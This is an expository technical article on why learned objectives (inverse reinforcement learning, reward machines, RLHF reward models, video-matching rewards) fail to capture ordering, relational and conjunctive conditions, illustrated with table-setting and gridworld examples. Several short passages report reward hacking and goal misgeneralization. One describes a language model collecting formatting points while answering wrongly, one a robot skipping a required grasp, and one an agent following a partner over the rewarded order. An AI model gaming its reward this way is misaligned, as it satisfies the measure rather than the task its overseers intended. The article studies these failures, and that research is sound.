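# Temporal and relational conditions that learned objectives tend to drop

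## What it means for a learned objective to lose a condition

A learned objective is a measure of success that a computer program infers from examples of what people want, rather than one written by hand. It may be a reward function inferred from demonstrations, a rule inferred from examples, or a scoring model trained on human preferences. People use learned objectives when a goal is easier to show than to spell out, as with driving, housework or the quality of a written answer. The inference can leave out a condition that the person had in mind. The question is whether this happens more often with some kinds of condition, such as a required order of events, a relation between objects, or a requirement that several conditions hold together.

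A robot setting a table might have to follow three rules: put the large plate down before the small plate, place the fork to the left of the plate, and never pass its hand over the centrepiece. If its objective awards one point for each of the eight pieces on the table, the robot scores eight whether it follows all three rules or puts the small plate down first, leaves the fork on the right, and reaches across the centrepiece. The eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 different orders, and the objective gives full marks to all of them, although the large plate precedes the small one in exactly half.

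In a real version of this task, described in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) recorded people setting a table and had a program infer the rules from the recordings. The true rules were that the large plate is placed before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, that the wrists stay out of a zone around the centrepiece, and that every piece the meal calls for reaches the table. The order mattered because the plates and bowl were stacked, as *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) explains in describing a robot arm that did the same task. The fork rule is added here for illustration. In the recorded task, each piece had a fixed target position, so no rule had to relate one piece's position to another's.

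A few terms make the example precise. A state is a snapshot: where every piece is and where the hands are. An action is what the robot does next, such as picking which piece to place. A trace is the whole sequence of states and actions, from bare table to finished one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define a specification as a set of traces, the acceptable ones, which amounts to a score of 1 for every trace in the set and 0 for every other. A reward function usually works on a smaller scale. It attaches a number r(s, a) to each state and action, and the trace earns the sum

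R = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came before, it is a Markov reward.

A single state shows whether the fork is on the table. A single state also shows whether the hand is over the centrepiece, and the rule is broken if any state in the trace shows this. (Strictly, this is a relation between the hand and the centrepiece, but a centrepiece that never moves is just a region of space.) "The fork is left of the plate" also concerns one state, but it compares the positions of two objects. Checking the order of the plates takes more than one state. In linear temporal logic, a notation for such rules, the order is written "(not small) until large", meaning that the small plate stays off the table until the large plate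 is on it. A conjunctive requirement takes the lowest score among its parts. If each of three parts scores 1 or 0, the whole scores min(c₁, c₂, c₃), so meeting only two of them scores 0.

### Three ways to learn an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to find a reward function that would make the demonstrator's actions a good choice. A robot can then train on that reward instead of copying the actions. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most methods run as a loop of two coupled steps. In a common version, the designer picks features, such as the number of pieces on the table or the distance from hand to centrepiece, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program guesses weights, finds the best behaviour under them, compares it with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights, and repeats. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference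 using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the target as an equation in which the best behaviour under the final weights has the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's. If the designer left something out of the features, no choice of weights can add it to the reward.

Program synthesis from examples infers a program from pairs of inputs and outputs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, describe a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to reformat it. The user types a few finished rows, and the software searches for a program that reproduces them, as Microsoft Excel's FlashFill does at scale. The inferred program is then the standard for every row the user did not fill in.

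Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The usual reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y), and takes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B to be

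σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training a reward model widens the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that people have judged. The model scores a whole answer at once, so unlike a Markov reward, it could in principle respond to the order of the answer's parts. Lambert still describes the signal as a proxy for the true objective, and RLHF is now one of a longer series of training stages.

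### The minimal-pair test

A minimal pair is two traces that are alike except that one meets a condition and the other breaks it. A learned objective has dropped an intended condition if, for some minimal pair, it scores the trace that breaks the condition at least as high as the one that meets it. In the plates example, two recordings of the same table-laying might differ only in which plate is placed first. The one-point-per-piece objective gives both recordings eight points, so it has dropped the ordering condition.

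The reverse test finds spurious conditions. In this test, the two traces differ only in something the person does not care about, such as whether the fork or the spoon goes down first, but the objective still scores them differently. Shah and colleagues found that their program added a rule of this kind.

Fair pairs are harder to build than to define. Li, He and colleagues (2026) built thousands of them in *IsoVRBench* to test reward models that score generated videos. Each pair had to meet three requirements: people must be able to perceive the change, nothing else may change, and the altered video must still look like something a generator could have produced. To test sensitivity to order, they cut a clip into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place, which leaves every frame intact. They count a tie as an error, as the definition above does. With the models at their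 default settings, the best of nine preferred the original in 60.8% of 1,000 such pairs. Chance would give 50%, and human raters got all 45 pairs in a sample right. Almost any learned scoring model will get some pair wrong, so the share it gets right is a more useful measure of how much of the condition survived than a single failure.

Sometimes changing whether a condition holds also changes other parts of the trace. If the small plate must end up resting on the large one, a robot that starts with the small plate has to lift it again later, which makes the trace longer. An objective that rewarded only the finished stack, with a small penalty for time, would therefore score the correct order higher even though its formula contained no ordering rule. It would not count as having dropped the condition, because the test compares scores rather than formulas.

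### Four ways to fail

**The objective cannot express the condition.** Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that must reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must cross a drying tile before it recharges. Two routes can cover the same tiles, one crossing the water and then the drying tile, the other crossing the drying tile and then the water. Only the first is acceptable. A reward that depends only on the robot's position gives both routes the same total (ignoring discounting), whatever value it assigns to each tile.

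The plates are a poor example of this failure because they stay where the robot puts them. A state with the small plate down and no large plate already violates the condition, so a Markov reward can penalize it. Water leaves no such record unless the designer adds a "wet" marker to the state, which requires knowing beforehand that wetness matters. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this need to know the relevant memory in advance as a limitation of traditional IRL.

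**The objective could express the condition, but the data do not determine it.** If every demonstrator sets the plate down in the same spot, "the fork is left of the plate" and "the fork is twenty centimetres from the table's left edge" fit the demonstrations equally well. They differ only when someone moves the plate, so a demonstration with the plate elsewhere would distinguish them, but a hundred more of the same kind would not. As Chan and Cotterell point out, any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that disagree on other inputs, so choosing among them requires a prior preference for some programs over others. In IRL, even a reward of zero everywhere fits the demonstrations, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's.

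**The condition is present but outweighed.** In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model whose scores depended on correctness, but often more on style. They trained it on a public set of preferences and tested it on *RM-Bench* (2024), which presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model picked the correct answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style. That fell to 42.4%, below chance, when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and rose to 87.6% when the correct answer had the richer style.

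Minimal pairs alone can miss this failure. For example, an objective might add one point for laying the plates in the right order and subtract a tenth of a point for every second the job takes. It ranks every minimal pair correctly, because the two traces in a pair take equally long by definition. But it favours the wrong order whenever that order saves more than ten seconds. To catch this, the tester also needs to compare traces where the one that breaks the condition gains something the person would not accept in exchange. An objective that fails this comparison does not enforce the condition, and in that sense has also dropped it.

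Requirements that several conditions all hold are especially easy to lose, because when a reward adds up points for each condition, points for one can make up for failing another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple case with a hand-written reward, where a language model earned the points for good formatting while getting the problem wrong. The fix was to multiply the correctness score by the formatting score instead of adding the two.

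**The objective contains the condition, but the trained system fails to carry it out.** *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and was repeatedly penalised. The reward had always included the ordering condition, as a minimal pair of traces would have shown, but the agent had learned to follow its partner.

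A learned objective can lose a condition even when training includes some situations that would expose the mistake. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Under a standard training method, the mouse still headed for the corner unless roughly 10% or more of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about the same in a second environment and about 1% in a third.

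A robot may set plates down in the wrong order because its objective is bad or because it learned a good objective badly. Scoring the robot's own trace with the objective helps tell these cases apart. If the trace scores worse than a correct one would, the objective has the condition and the training is at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can also occur together. The sphere-following agent and the fork measured from the table's edge are similar in that the evidence fits more than one goal. The fork demonstrations leave the objective open, whereas the objective for the spheres is settled and the rewards leave open what the agent will pursue. An objective is at fault when it cannot express a condition, when the data leave the condition undetermined, or when something else outweighs it. The agent's failure with the spheres is not a fault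 of the objective, so it is not evidence that learned objectives lose ordering conditions.

### What "systematic" would mean

Every learning method makes mistakes, so a collection of dropped conditions, however long, does not establish a pattern. The hypothesis that the losses are systematic has two parts:

1. Learned objectives drop intended conditions more often than they add spurious ones.
2. They drop temporal, relational and conjunctive conditions more often than conditions on a single state.

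Either part could be true without the other. A learner that lost conditions of every kind at the same rate and added none would support only the first. A learner that missed a few real ordering rules but added many unnecessary ones might support only the second.

To judge whether a learner drops conditions more often than it adds them, we need to know how many chances it had to do each. Eight pieces make 28 pairs. The stack of large plate, small plate and bowl fixes the order of three of those pairs, which leaves 25 where a learner could add an order that nobody intended. A learner that erred equally often on every pair would add about eight rules for each one it dropped. A fair comparison is therefore between the share of intended conditions that were dropped and the share of possible spurious conditions that were added. Outside a closed list like this one, nobody can count the possible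 spurious conditions, so only raw counts are available.

Shah and colleagues sort the orders their program infers into correct ones, incorrect ones that reverse a true rule, and "extra" ones. A reversed rule counts as both a dropped condition and an added one. Shah and colleagues also note that extra orders over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour, so in that task, drops and additions would not be equally harmful even if they occurred at the same rate.

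The second part requires checking whether the same learner, trained on the same data, kept "the fork is on the table" while losing "the fork is left of the plate". Even then, the cause may lie in the demonstrations, which all show the fork on the table but perhaps never show the plate outside its usual place. Such a loss still counts towards the hypothesis, which concerns how often conditions are lost, not why. The remedy does depend on the cause. Moving the plate in a few demonstrations would probably be enough for the learner to recover the fork rule, but a reward that depends only on where the robot is standing can't represent the drying rule, however many demonstrations are added.

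## Ordering conditions and rewards that judge one moment at a time

A Markov reward can enforce the order of the plates, but a reward based only on the robot's position cannot enforce the drying rule. Whether a reward can enforce a condition depends on how much of the past the condition refers to and how much of that past can be recovered from the present state.

### Writing an order down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about a trace out of simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the large plate is on the table". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use these symbols:

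| Symbol | Reading | True at a step when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ¬a | not a | a is false at that step |
| a ∧ b | a and b | both are true at that step |
| a ∨ b | a or b | at least one is true at that step |
| a → b | if a, then b | a is false or b is true at that step |
| ○a | next a | a is true at the following step |
| □a | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| ◇a | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
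| a U b | a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |

"b must not happen until a has happened" is written as (¬b) U a. The formula is slightly stricter than the English, because it fails if a never happens. For example, a robot that puts down no plates violates (¬small) U large. If that should be allowed, the right formula is ((¬b) U a) ∨ □¬b, which also accepts traces where b never happens.

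"Do these in order" is more ambiguous than it sounds. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) has an agent that must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava:

¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U (pick ∧ (¬lava U door))))

An agent that walks through the door first, then visits the egg, the pickaxe and the door again, satisfies this formula. Requiring the agent to stay away from the door until it has the pickaxe would mean adding (¬door) U pick. A learner could recover the sequence but miss this prohibition, since demonstrations in which nobody visits the door early fit the formula with or without that condition.

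### How much history the drying rule needs

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the drying rule with operators that refer to the past. Ha means that a has held at every step so far, Pa that it has held at least once, and a S b that it has held at every step since b last held. Water tiles are blue, drying tiles brown and recharging tiles yellow:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

Whenever the robot is on a recharging tile and has ever been in water, it has crossed a drying tile since it was last in water.

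Checking this takes two bits of history. The first records whether the robot is wet, so water switches it on and a drying tile switches it off. The second switches on if the robot ever recharges while wet, and then stays on.

| Route | Wet after first tile | Wet after second tile | On recharging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water, then drying tile | yes | no | acceptable |
| Drying tile, then water | no | yes | unacceptable |

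Nothing else about the route matters, including its length and the number of times the robot got wet. The second bit is needed because the rule applies to the whole trace, so a robot that recharges wet has broken it even if it later dries off and recharges again. An objective that only subtracts a large penalty at the moment of a wet recharge doesn't need the second bit.

Without the wet bit, only discounting could give the two routes different totals. Suppose a water tile is worth w, a drying tile is worth d, and the value of whichever comes second is multiplied by a factor g below 1. The acceptable route crosses water first and earns w + gd, while the unacceptable one earns d + gw. The acceptable route earns more only if w is greater than d. Now take two routes that each cross only one of these tiles, at the same moment. The route through the drying tile is acceptable and the route through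 water is not, so d has to be greater than w, and no choice of values gets both comparisons right.

The same arithmetic can also make a Markov reward add an order that nobody asked for, as well as leave out a required one. If a robot may do a 2-point errand and a 1-point errand in either order, discounting gives the higher total to the trace that does the 2-point errand first. By the minimal-pair test, this preference is a spurious condition, although usually a weak one.

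### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that say what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of traces. For each, they proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments.

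One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. The states could be two rooms, each with a red and a green button. The agent starts in the left room and switches rooms after pressing either button. It may press red on the left and green on the right, or the reverse, but not the same colour in both rooms.

A Markov reward attaches a number to each button in each room. Write L for a reward in the left room and R for a reward in the right room, already discounted for coming one step later. Over one round of the two rooms, the four policies earn:

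- red then green: L(red) + R(green)
- green then red: L(green) + R(red)
- red both times: L(red) + R(red)
- green both times: L(green) + R(green)

The first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two, because both pairs contain all four numbers. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no reward of this kind separates them. A reward that could depend on the previous press could separate them by giving one point whenever the colour changes.

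"Always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason. Going north everywhere or east everywhere is acceptable, but the reward for each step cannot depend on which direction the agent took elsewhere. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, so the failures also occur outside specially built cases. This is little evidence of how often they affect tasks that people want done, because people don't choose tasks at random.

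An efficient test can determine whether a task has a Markov reward and produce that reward if it exists, but the test requires a complete description of a finite environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

#### Getting the best behaviour right and the rest wrong

The limit seems less serious if a reward only has to make one policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can do this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. In one fixed grid, a designer could therefore get the wet robot to take the right route by rewarding each step along it. But the reward would not connect water with drying, so if someone moved the water, the robot would still be rewarded for taking the old route.

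Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. Under that standard they derive three conditions:

- A Markov reward can combine several other Markov rewards only as a weighted sum, or in a way that ranks policies identically.
- If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable traces the same way, the totals they give differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5.) So no Markov reward can keep another's ranking while making each further point worth less than the last.
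- For a task about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", a suitable reward exists in each environment, but except in trivial cases no one reward works in all of them.

None of these is an ordering condition, but the first two share a cause with the wet robot case. Under a Markov reward, there is always a best policy that looks only at the present state, but the right choice in these tasks can depend on what has already happened. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, say that most methods that learn rewards assume a Markov reward, so they have the same limit whatever data they receive.

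### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply is that whether a reward is Markov depends on the choice of state, so adding the wet bit to the state makes the reward Markov again. A reward machine adds such memory systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small device with a fixed number of internal states that reads events as they happen and outputs rewards.

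For the table task, suppose the designer lists three events: the robot places the large plate, the small plate or the bowl. The machine starts in the state "nothing yet" and follows these rules:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | Large plate | Large plate down | 0 |
| Nothing yet | Small plate or bowl | Failed | 0 |
| Large plate down | Small plate | Both plates down | 0 |
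| Large plate down | Bowl | Failed | 0 |
| Both plates down | Bowl | Done | 1 |
| Any of these three | None of the listed events | No change | 0 |

At each step the robot acts and the environment moves from state s to state s′. A labelling function L reports which of the listed events have just occurred. The machine, in state u, uses that report to look up its next state and the reward:

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

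where δᵤ and δᵣ stand for the third and fourth columns of the table. If the robot places the large plate, a fork, the small plate and the bowl, the machine passes through "large plate down", stays there for the fork, moves to "both plates down" and pays 1 at the end. If the small plate comes first, the machine goes straight to "failed" and pays nothing.

The reward is Markov in the pair (s, u) but not in the table state s alone, because placing the bowl earns 1 in one machine state and 0 in the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore works on the pair. The agent must also observe u, because the right next action may depend on it. The drying rule needs a machine with only three states: dry, wet and failed.

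Reward machines have a fixed number of states, so they cannot count without an upper bound, though they can count eight pieces on a table. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and proved that reward machines and LTL can each express tasks that the other cannot. A reward machine can give graded scores, whereas an LTL formula is only satisfied or not. But LTL can express "eventually reach the goal" over an endless trace. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the goal at each step is certain to satisfy this formula, and an agent with no chance never does. A reward machine's scores cannot jump like that between two almost identical policies. Neither difference matters much for a household task with a definite end.

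#### When the learner does not know what to remember

A designer who knows that wetness matters adds one bit to the state, but a learner that has to find this out from demonstrations faces a much larger problem, since any part of the past could be relevant. For the table, recording which of the eight pieces are down takes 2⁸ = 256 states, and recording the order they were placed in takes 109,601, while the machine above has five states. A robot that can move in four directions has more than a trillion possible histories after twenty moves.

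This growth is the "curse of history" that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give as a reason not to put the whole past into the state. In their method, the fit of a candidate rule depends only on how often the demonstrator satisfies the rule and how often random actions would. They can estimate both probabilities without listing every history, but they still need a pool of candidate rules to choose from.

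Another approach is to infer the reward machine. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a mining task where the agent must pick up equipment, find ore and take it to market, in that order. Ore delivered without equipment earns nothing. Existing algorithms search for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards received so far. If the price of ore varies even a little, either no machine fits or the fitted one becomes enormous, with extra states that only fit the noise. Their method instead lets each transition produce a range of rewards, given a known bound on the noise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) continues this line of work. Other methods, such as the one in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), request further traces to distinguish between the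 machines that still fit.

Preferring small machines also makes the search more likely to drop conditions than to add them. Suppose the agent has always happened to pick up the equipment before finding ore. A machine that ignores equipment then fits all the evidence with one fewer state, so the search selects it. The search adds an ordering rule only once some trace shows that breaking the order reduces the reward. Noise tends to have the opposite effect, adding unnecessary states and spurious conditions.

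The event list is also a weak point, because a machine can only enforce an order among events that the labelling function identifies. If no label covers water, no amount of data will produce the drying rule. Listing events is still less work for a designer than listing the orders among them.

#### When the environment keeps the record

Some ordering conditions need no added memory. When a robot stacks plates, the finished stack shows the order in which it placed them, or at least that it corrected the order. If the plates stand side by side, the final arrangement doesn't show which one the robot placed first, so a reward for the finished table cannot enforce the order, although a reward applied at every step can.

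Skalse and Abate describe the extreme case, a tree-shaped environment where only one path leads to each state. The current state then contains the whole history, and the limit on reshaping rewards disappears. They add that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

An ordering condition is at risk when the events it orders leave no trace in what the objective measures, not merely because it concerns order. A fair test of whether learners drop ordering conditions more often than others would have to separate the cases that leave a trace, like stacked plates, from those that don't, like puddles. Otherwise, a benchmark made up mostly of the first kind would make learners look better than one made up mostly of the second.

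### Rewards that match video frames

A reward that depends on the whole trace may still not depend on the order of events in it. Some methods learn a task from one or two videos, without any record of the demonstrator's actions. They use an image-recognition network to convert each frame into a list of numbers, so that similar frames get similar numbers, and score the robot by how well its frames match the demonstration's.

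Many of them do the matching by optimal transport. Each of the robot's T frames carries 1/T of a unit of weight, and the program ships this weight to the demonstration's frames, which must all receive equal shares. Shipping between two frames costs the distance between them. The program finds the cheapest plan μ*, and frame oₜ earns the negative of its share of the cost:

rₜ = −Σⱼ d(oₜ, õⱼ) μ*ₜⱼ

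where õⱼ is frame j of the demonstration. Nothing in this calculation refers to the time at which a frame occurred. If the robot performs the task backwards, each of its frames still has a perfect partner in the demonstration, only at a different position, and the total cost is the same.

In a three-frame example from Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, a demonstrator waits in one place and then moves to a second. A robot that moves to the second place at once and then comes back produces the same three frames in a different order, and therefore gets the same score. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the basic method as treating a trace as a bag of states.

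The reward for any one frame depends on the rest of the trace, because the shipping plan does, so in that sense it is not a Markov reward. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that the reward still ignores the order of frames because it compares them one at a time.

#### Two repairs that fail in other ways

Dynamic time warping, an older method from speech recognition, requires the matching to move forward through both videos, so a reversed performance scores badly. But the method doesn't limit how many of the robot's frames may match the same part of the demonstration. Huey and colleagues show that a robot can reach an intermediate step, stay there for almost the whole episode, and still collect a high reward. In one small grid, a trace that stalls at the second step scores as well as one that finishes the task.

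TemporalOT, a method from Fu and colleagues, uses optimal transport but matches each frame only to demonstration frames from roughly the same time. It also compares short runs of consecutive frames rather than single frames. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world collection, with two demonstrations each, its average success rate was 61.1%, compared with 27.8% or 35.5% for plain optimal transport, depending on the discount factor.

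The environment can compensate for an objective that ignores order more in some tasks than in others. At pressing a button, plain optimal transport with the higher discount factor already succeeded 88.8% of the time, and TemporalOT added less than four percentage points. When the robot had to grasp a stick before pushing a bottle with it, TemporalOT raised the success rate from 0% or 48.8%, depending on the discount factor, to 97.6%.

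TemporalOT assumes that the robot and the demonstrator move at the same speed. Even if the demonstration moves quickly through its later steps, the method assigns an equal share of the robot's time to each frame. Huey and colleagues construct a case where a slow robot that never finishes the task scores higher than one that does. *TimeRewarder* (2025) also reports near-zero success for TemporalOT when the traces differ from the demonstration.

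#### ORCA

Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) that scores whether the robot has passed through all the demonstration's frames in order, at whatever speed. They treat each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal. Let Pₜⱼ be close to 1 when the robot's frame at time t resembles subgoal j and close to 0 when it does not; they compute it as exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the frames and λ sets how quickly the value falls. Let Cₜⱼ measure how well the robot has covered subgoals 1 to j, in order, by time t. Then

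Cₜⱼ = max(Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ , Cₜ,ⱼ₋₁ · Pₜⱼ)

The first term keeps credit the robot has already earned. The second gives new credit for being at subgoal j, in proportion to how well the robot has covered the earlier subgoals. For the first subgoal, C is the best resemblance so far. With n subgoals, the reward at time t is Cₜ,ₙ₋₁ · Pₜₙ, so to earn reward the robot must have covered all the earlier subgoals and be at the last one now.

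Suppose a robot should visit three subgoals in the order A, B, C, and P is 0.9 when it is at a subgoal and 0.1 when it is not. If it follows this order, coverage of A is 0.9 after the first step. At the second step the robot is at B, so coverage of A and B becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At the third it is at C and earns 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the robot starts with B instead, coverage of A is only 0.1, so B adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. When it later reaches C, it earns 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081.

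| Robot's sequence | Optimal transport, total | ORCA, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ORCA, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | −0.105 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.729 | 0.819 |
| B, A, C | −0.105 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| C, B, A | −0.105 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.027 |

Optimal transport (with λ = 1 and no smoothing of the plan) gives all three sequences the same score, so it fails the minimal-pair test for the ordering condition. ORCA passes the test on these pairs.

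Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-world tasks with one demonstration per task, and sped up most of the demonstrations five to ten times. They defined return as the number of time steps spent in a successful state and reported it as a fraction of the expert's return. They also trained a simulated humanoid to reach four arm poses. These tasks had no expert, so the return is a raw count.

| Reward | Meta-world return | Humanoid return |
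| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | – |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | – |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 6.55 |
| Hand-written threshold rule | 0.16 | – |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 62.9 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 43.3 |

The rises from 0.11 to 0.50 and from 6.55 to 43.3 are ORCA's gains over the best frame-matching method. The threshold rule, which moves on to the next subgoal once the robot is close enough to the current one, also beat those methods on Meta-world. The full version of ORCA uses TemporalOT's reward for the first half of training. This helped when the demonstrations ran at normal speed (0.57 against 0.33) but hurt on the humanoid, where TemporalOT was almost no help.

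These gains reflect more than the value of enforcing order. Dynamic time warping also enforces order, yet it came last on Meta-world. Much of ORCA's advantage probably comes from tolerating differences in speed and requiring the robot to finish. The returns also measure task success rather than whether the robot followed the demonstrated sequence, so they would miss steps done out of order that didn't hurt the outcome.

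ORCA can also reward a robot that skips a step. Without pretraining, the robot with the stick learned to push the bottle directly with its arm. The arm started near the stick, so its frames already resembled the early subgoals, and it earned partial credit for a grasp that never took place. In the three-subgoal example, if the robot skips B but its frames at A resemble B with P = 0.5, it earns 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 for each step at C. That is over half of the full 0.729, and the robot reaches C sooner. Each skipped frame multiplies the reward by a low P, so *TimeRewarder* overstates the problem when it objects that ORCA lets a robot skip frames without penalty. But the penalty is small when the skipped frame looks much like its neighbours, and a gripper closed on a stick can look almost the same as a gripper next to one to a network trained to recognize images.

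## Relational conditions and the choice of what the learner measures

A gripper closed on a stick differs from a gripper next to one in the relation between the gripper and the stick. A relational condition is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of two or more objects, such as left_of(fork, plate). A condition on absolute position is about one object, as in "the fork is on the left half of the table". If moving the plate while the fork stays in place can change whether a condition holds, the condition is relational.

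"Left" also depends on a viewpoint. When two diners face each other, each wants the fork on their own left, so in table coordinates one fork is to the left of its plate and the other is to the right. To learn this as one rule rather than two conflicting ones, a learner would have to record where each diner sits as well as the table coordinates.

### Two rules that fit the same fork

Suppose that in every demonstration the plate is at (0, 0) and the fork at (−10, 0), measured in centimetres. "The fork is at (−10, 0)" and "the fork is 10 cm left of the plate" both fit the demonstrations. If the person moves the plate to (5, 0), the absolute rule still puts the fork at (−10, 0), while the relational rule puts it at (−5, 0). With exact measurements, one demonstration with the plate moved is enough to show which of the two rules the person is following.

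With noisy measurements it can take more. Suppose each measured position has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the person moves the plate by d in each of n demonstrations. The two rules then disagree by d about where the fork belongs. A learner that averages the measurements and picks the rule with the closer prediction is wrong with probability

Φ(−d√n / (σ√5))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The 5 would be a 4 if the learner knew the plate's position exactly.) Keeping the risk of error below 1% takes at least 27.1(σ/d)² demonstrations:

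| Plate moved by | Demonstrations needed, 1 cm noise | Demonstrations needed, 2 cm noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 1 | 2 |
| 5 cm | 2 | 5 |
| 2 cm | 7 | 28 |
| 1 cm | 28 | 109 |

Moving the plate twice as far does as much as quadrupling the number of demonstrations.

Noise can also favour the wrong rule. Some learners select the feature that varies least across demonstrations. If the plate never moves, noise gives the fork's measured position a variance of σ², but its measured distance from the plate has variance 2σ² because it includes the errors in both positions. The absolute rule therefore looks more precise even if the person cares only about the fork's position relative to the plate. The relational rule looks more precise only when the standard deviation of the plate's true position exceeds σ.

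This matters for task-parameterized models, which *The Art of Imitation* (2024) uses to learn long robot tasks. These models describe a movement from several coordinate frames, some attached to objects and others to the robot or the room, and combine the descriptions. The standard version gives the most weight to the frame in which the demonstrations agree most closely.

The learner could also measure from an object other than the plate. If a glass always stands at (15, 0), then "25 cm left of the glass" fits too, and moving the plate and glass together would not rule it out. One exact demonstration in which every object moves by a different amount would distinguish all these rules. The distance may also be a spurious condition. If the person only meant "left of", the learner needs to see forks at different distances from the plate.

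### What the vocabulary can state

Many reward functions add up a score for each object. Suppose the score is P(plate position) + F(fork position), where the plate can be at 0 or 30 cm and the fork at −10 or 20 cm. The fork is in the right place for the pairs (0, −10) and (30, 20), and in the wrong place for (0, 20) and (30, −10). The two good arrangements have a combined score of P(0) + F(−10) + P(30) + F(20), and so do the two bad ones. So no choice of values for P and F can score both good arrangements above both bad ones, as in the button-pressing task with two rooms.

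Plain "left of" is an exception, because the plate's horizontal position minus the fork's is a sum of one term per object and is positive exactly when the fork is to the left. As a reward, this difference passes the minimal-pair test, but a robot that maximized it would push the plate and the fork to opposite ends of the table. Capping the reward at 10 cm would prevent this, but the cap applies to the difference between the positions, so the capped reward is no longer a sum of per-object scores.

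One remedy is to give the learner every pairwise relation, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. The eight pieces form 28 pairs, each with a left–right order and a front–back order, which makes 56 relations. Recording whether each piece is on the left or right half of the table, and on the front or back half, takes only 16 facts.

The more candidate conditions a learner measures, the more of them will hold in every demonstration by chance. If people placed the pieces at random, a given pair would have the same left–right order in all of m demonstrations with probability 2^(1−m). After five demonstrations, an average of 3.5 of the 56 relations would hold every time by chance, compared with one of the 16 absolute facts. After ten, the averages would be about 0.11 relations and 0.03 absolute facts. But people do not lay tables at random, and if every piece has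 its usual place, all the relations hold in every demonstration and more demonstrations of the same kind remove none of them.

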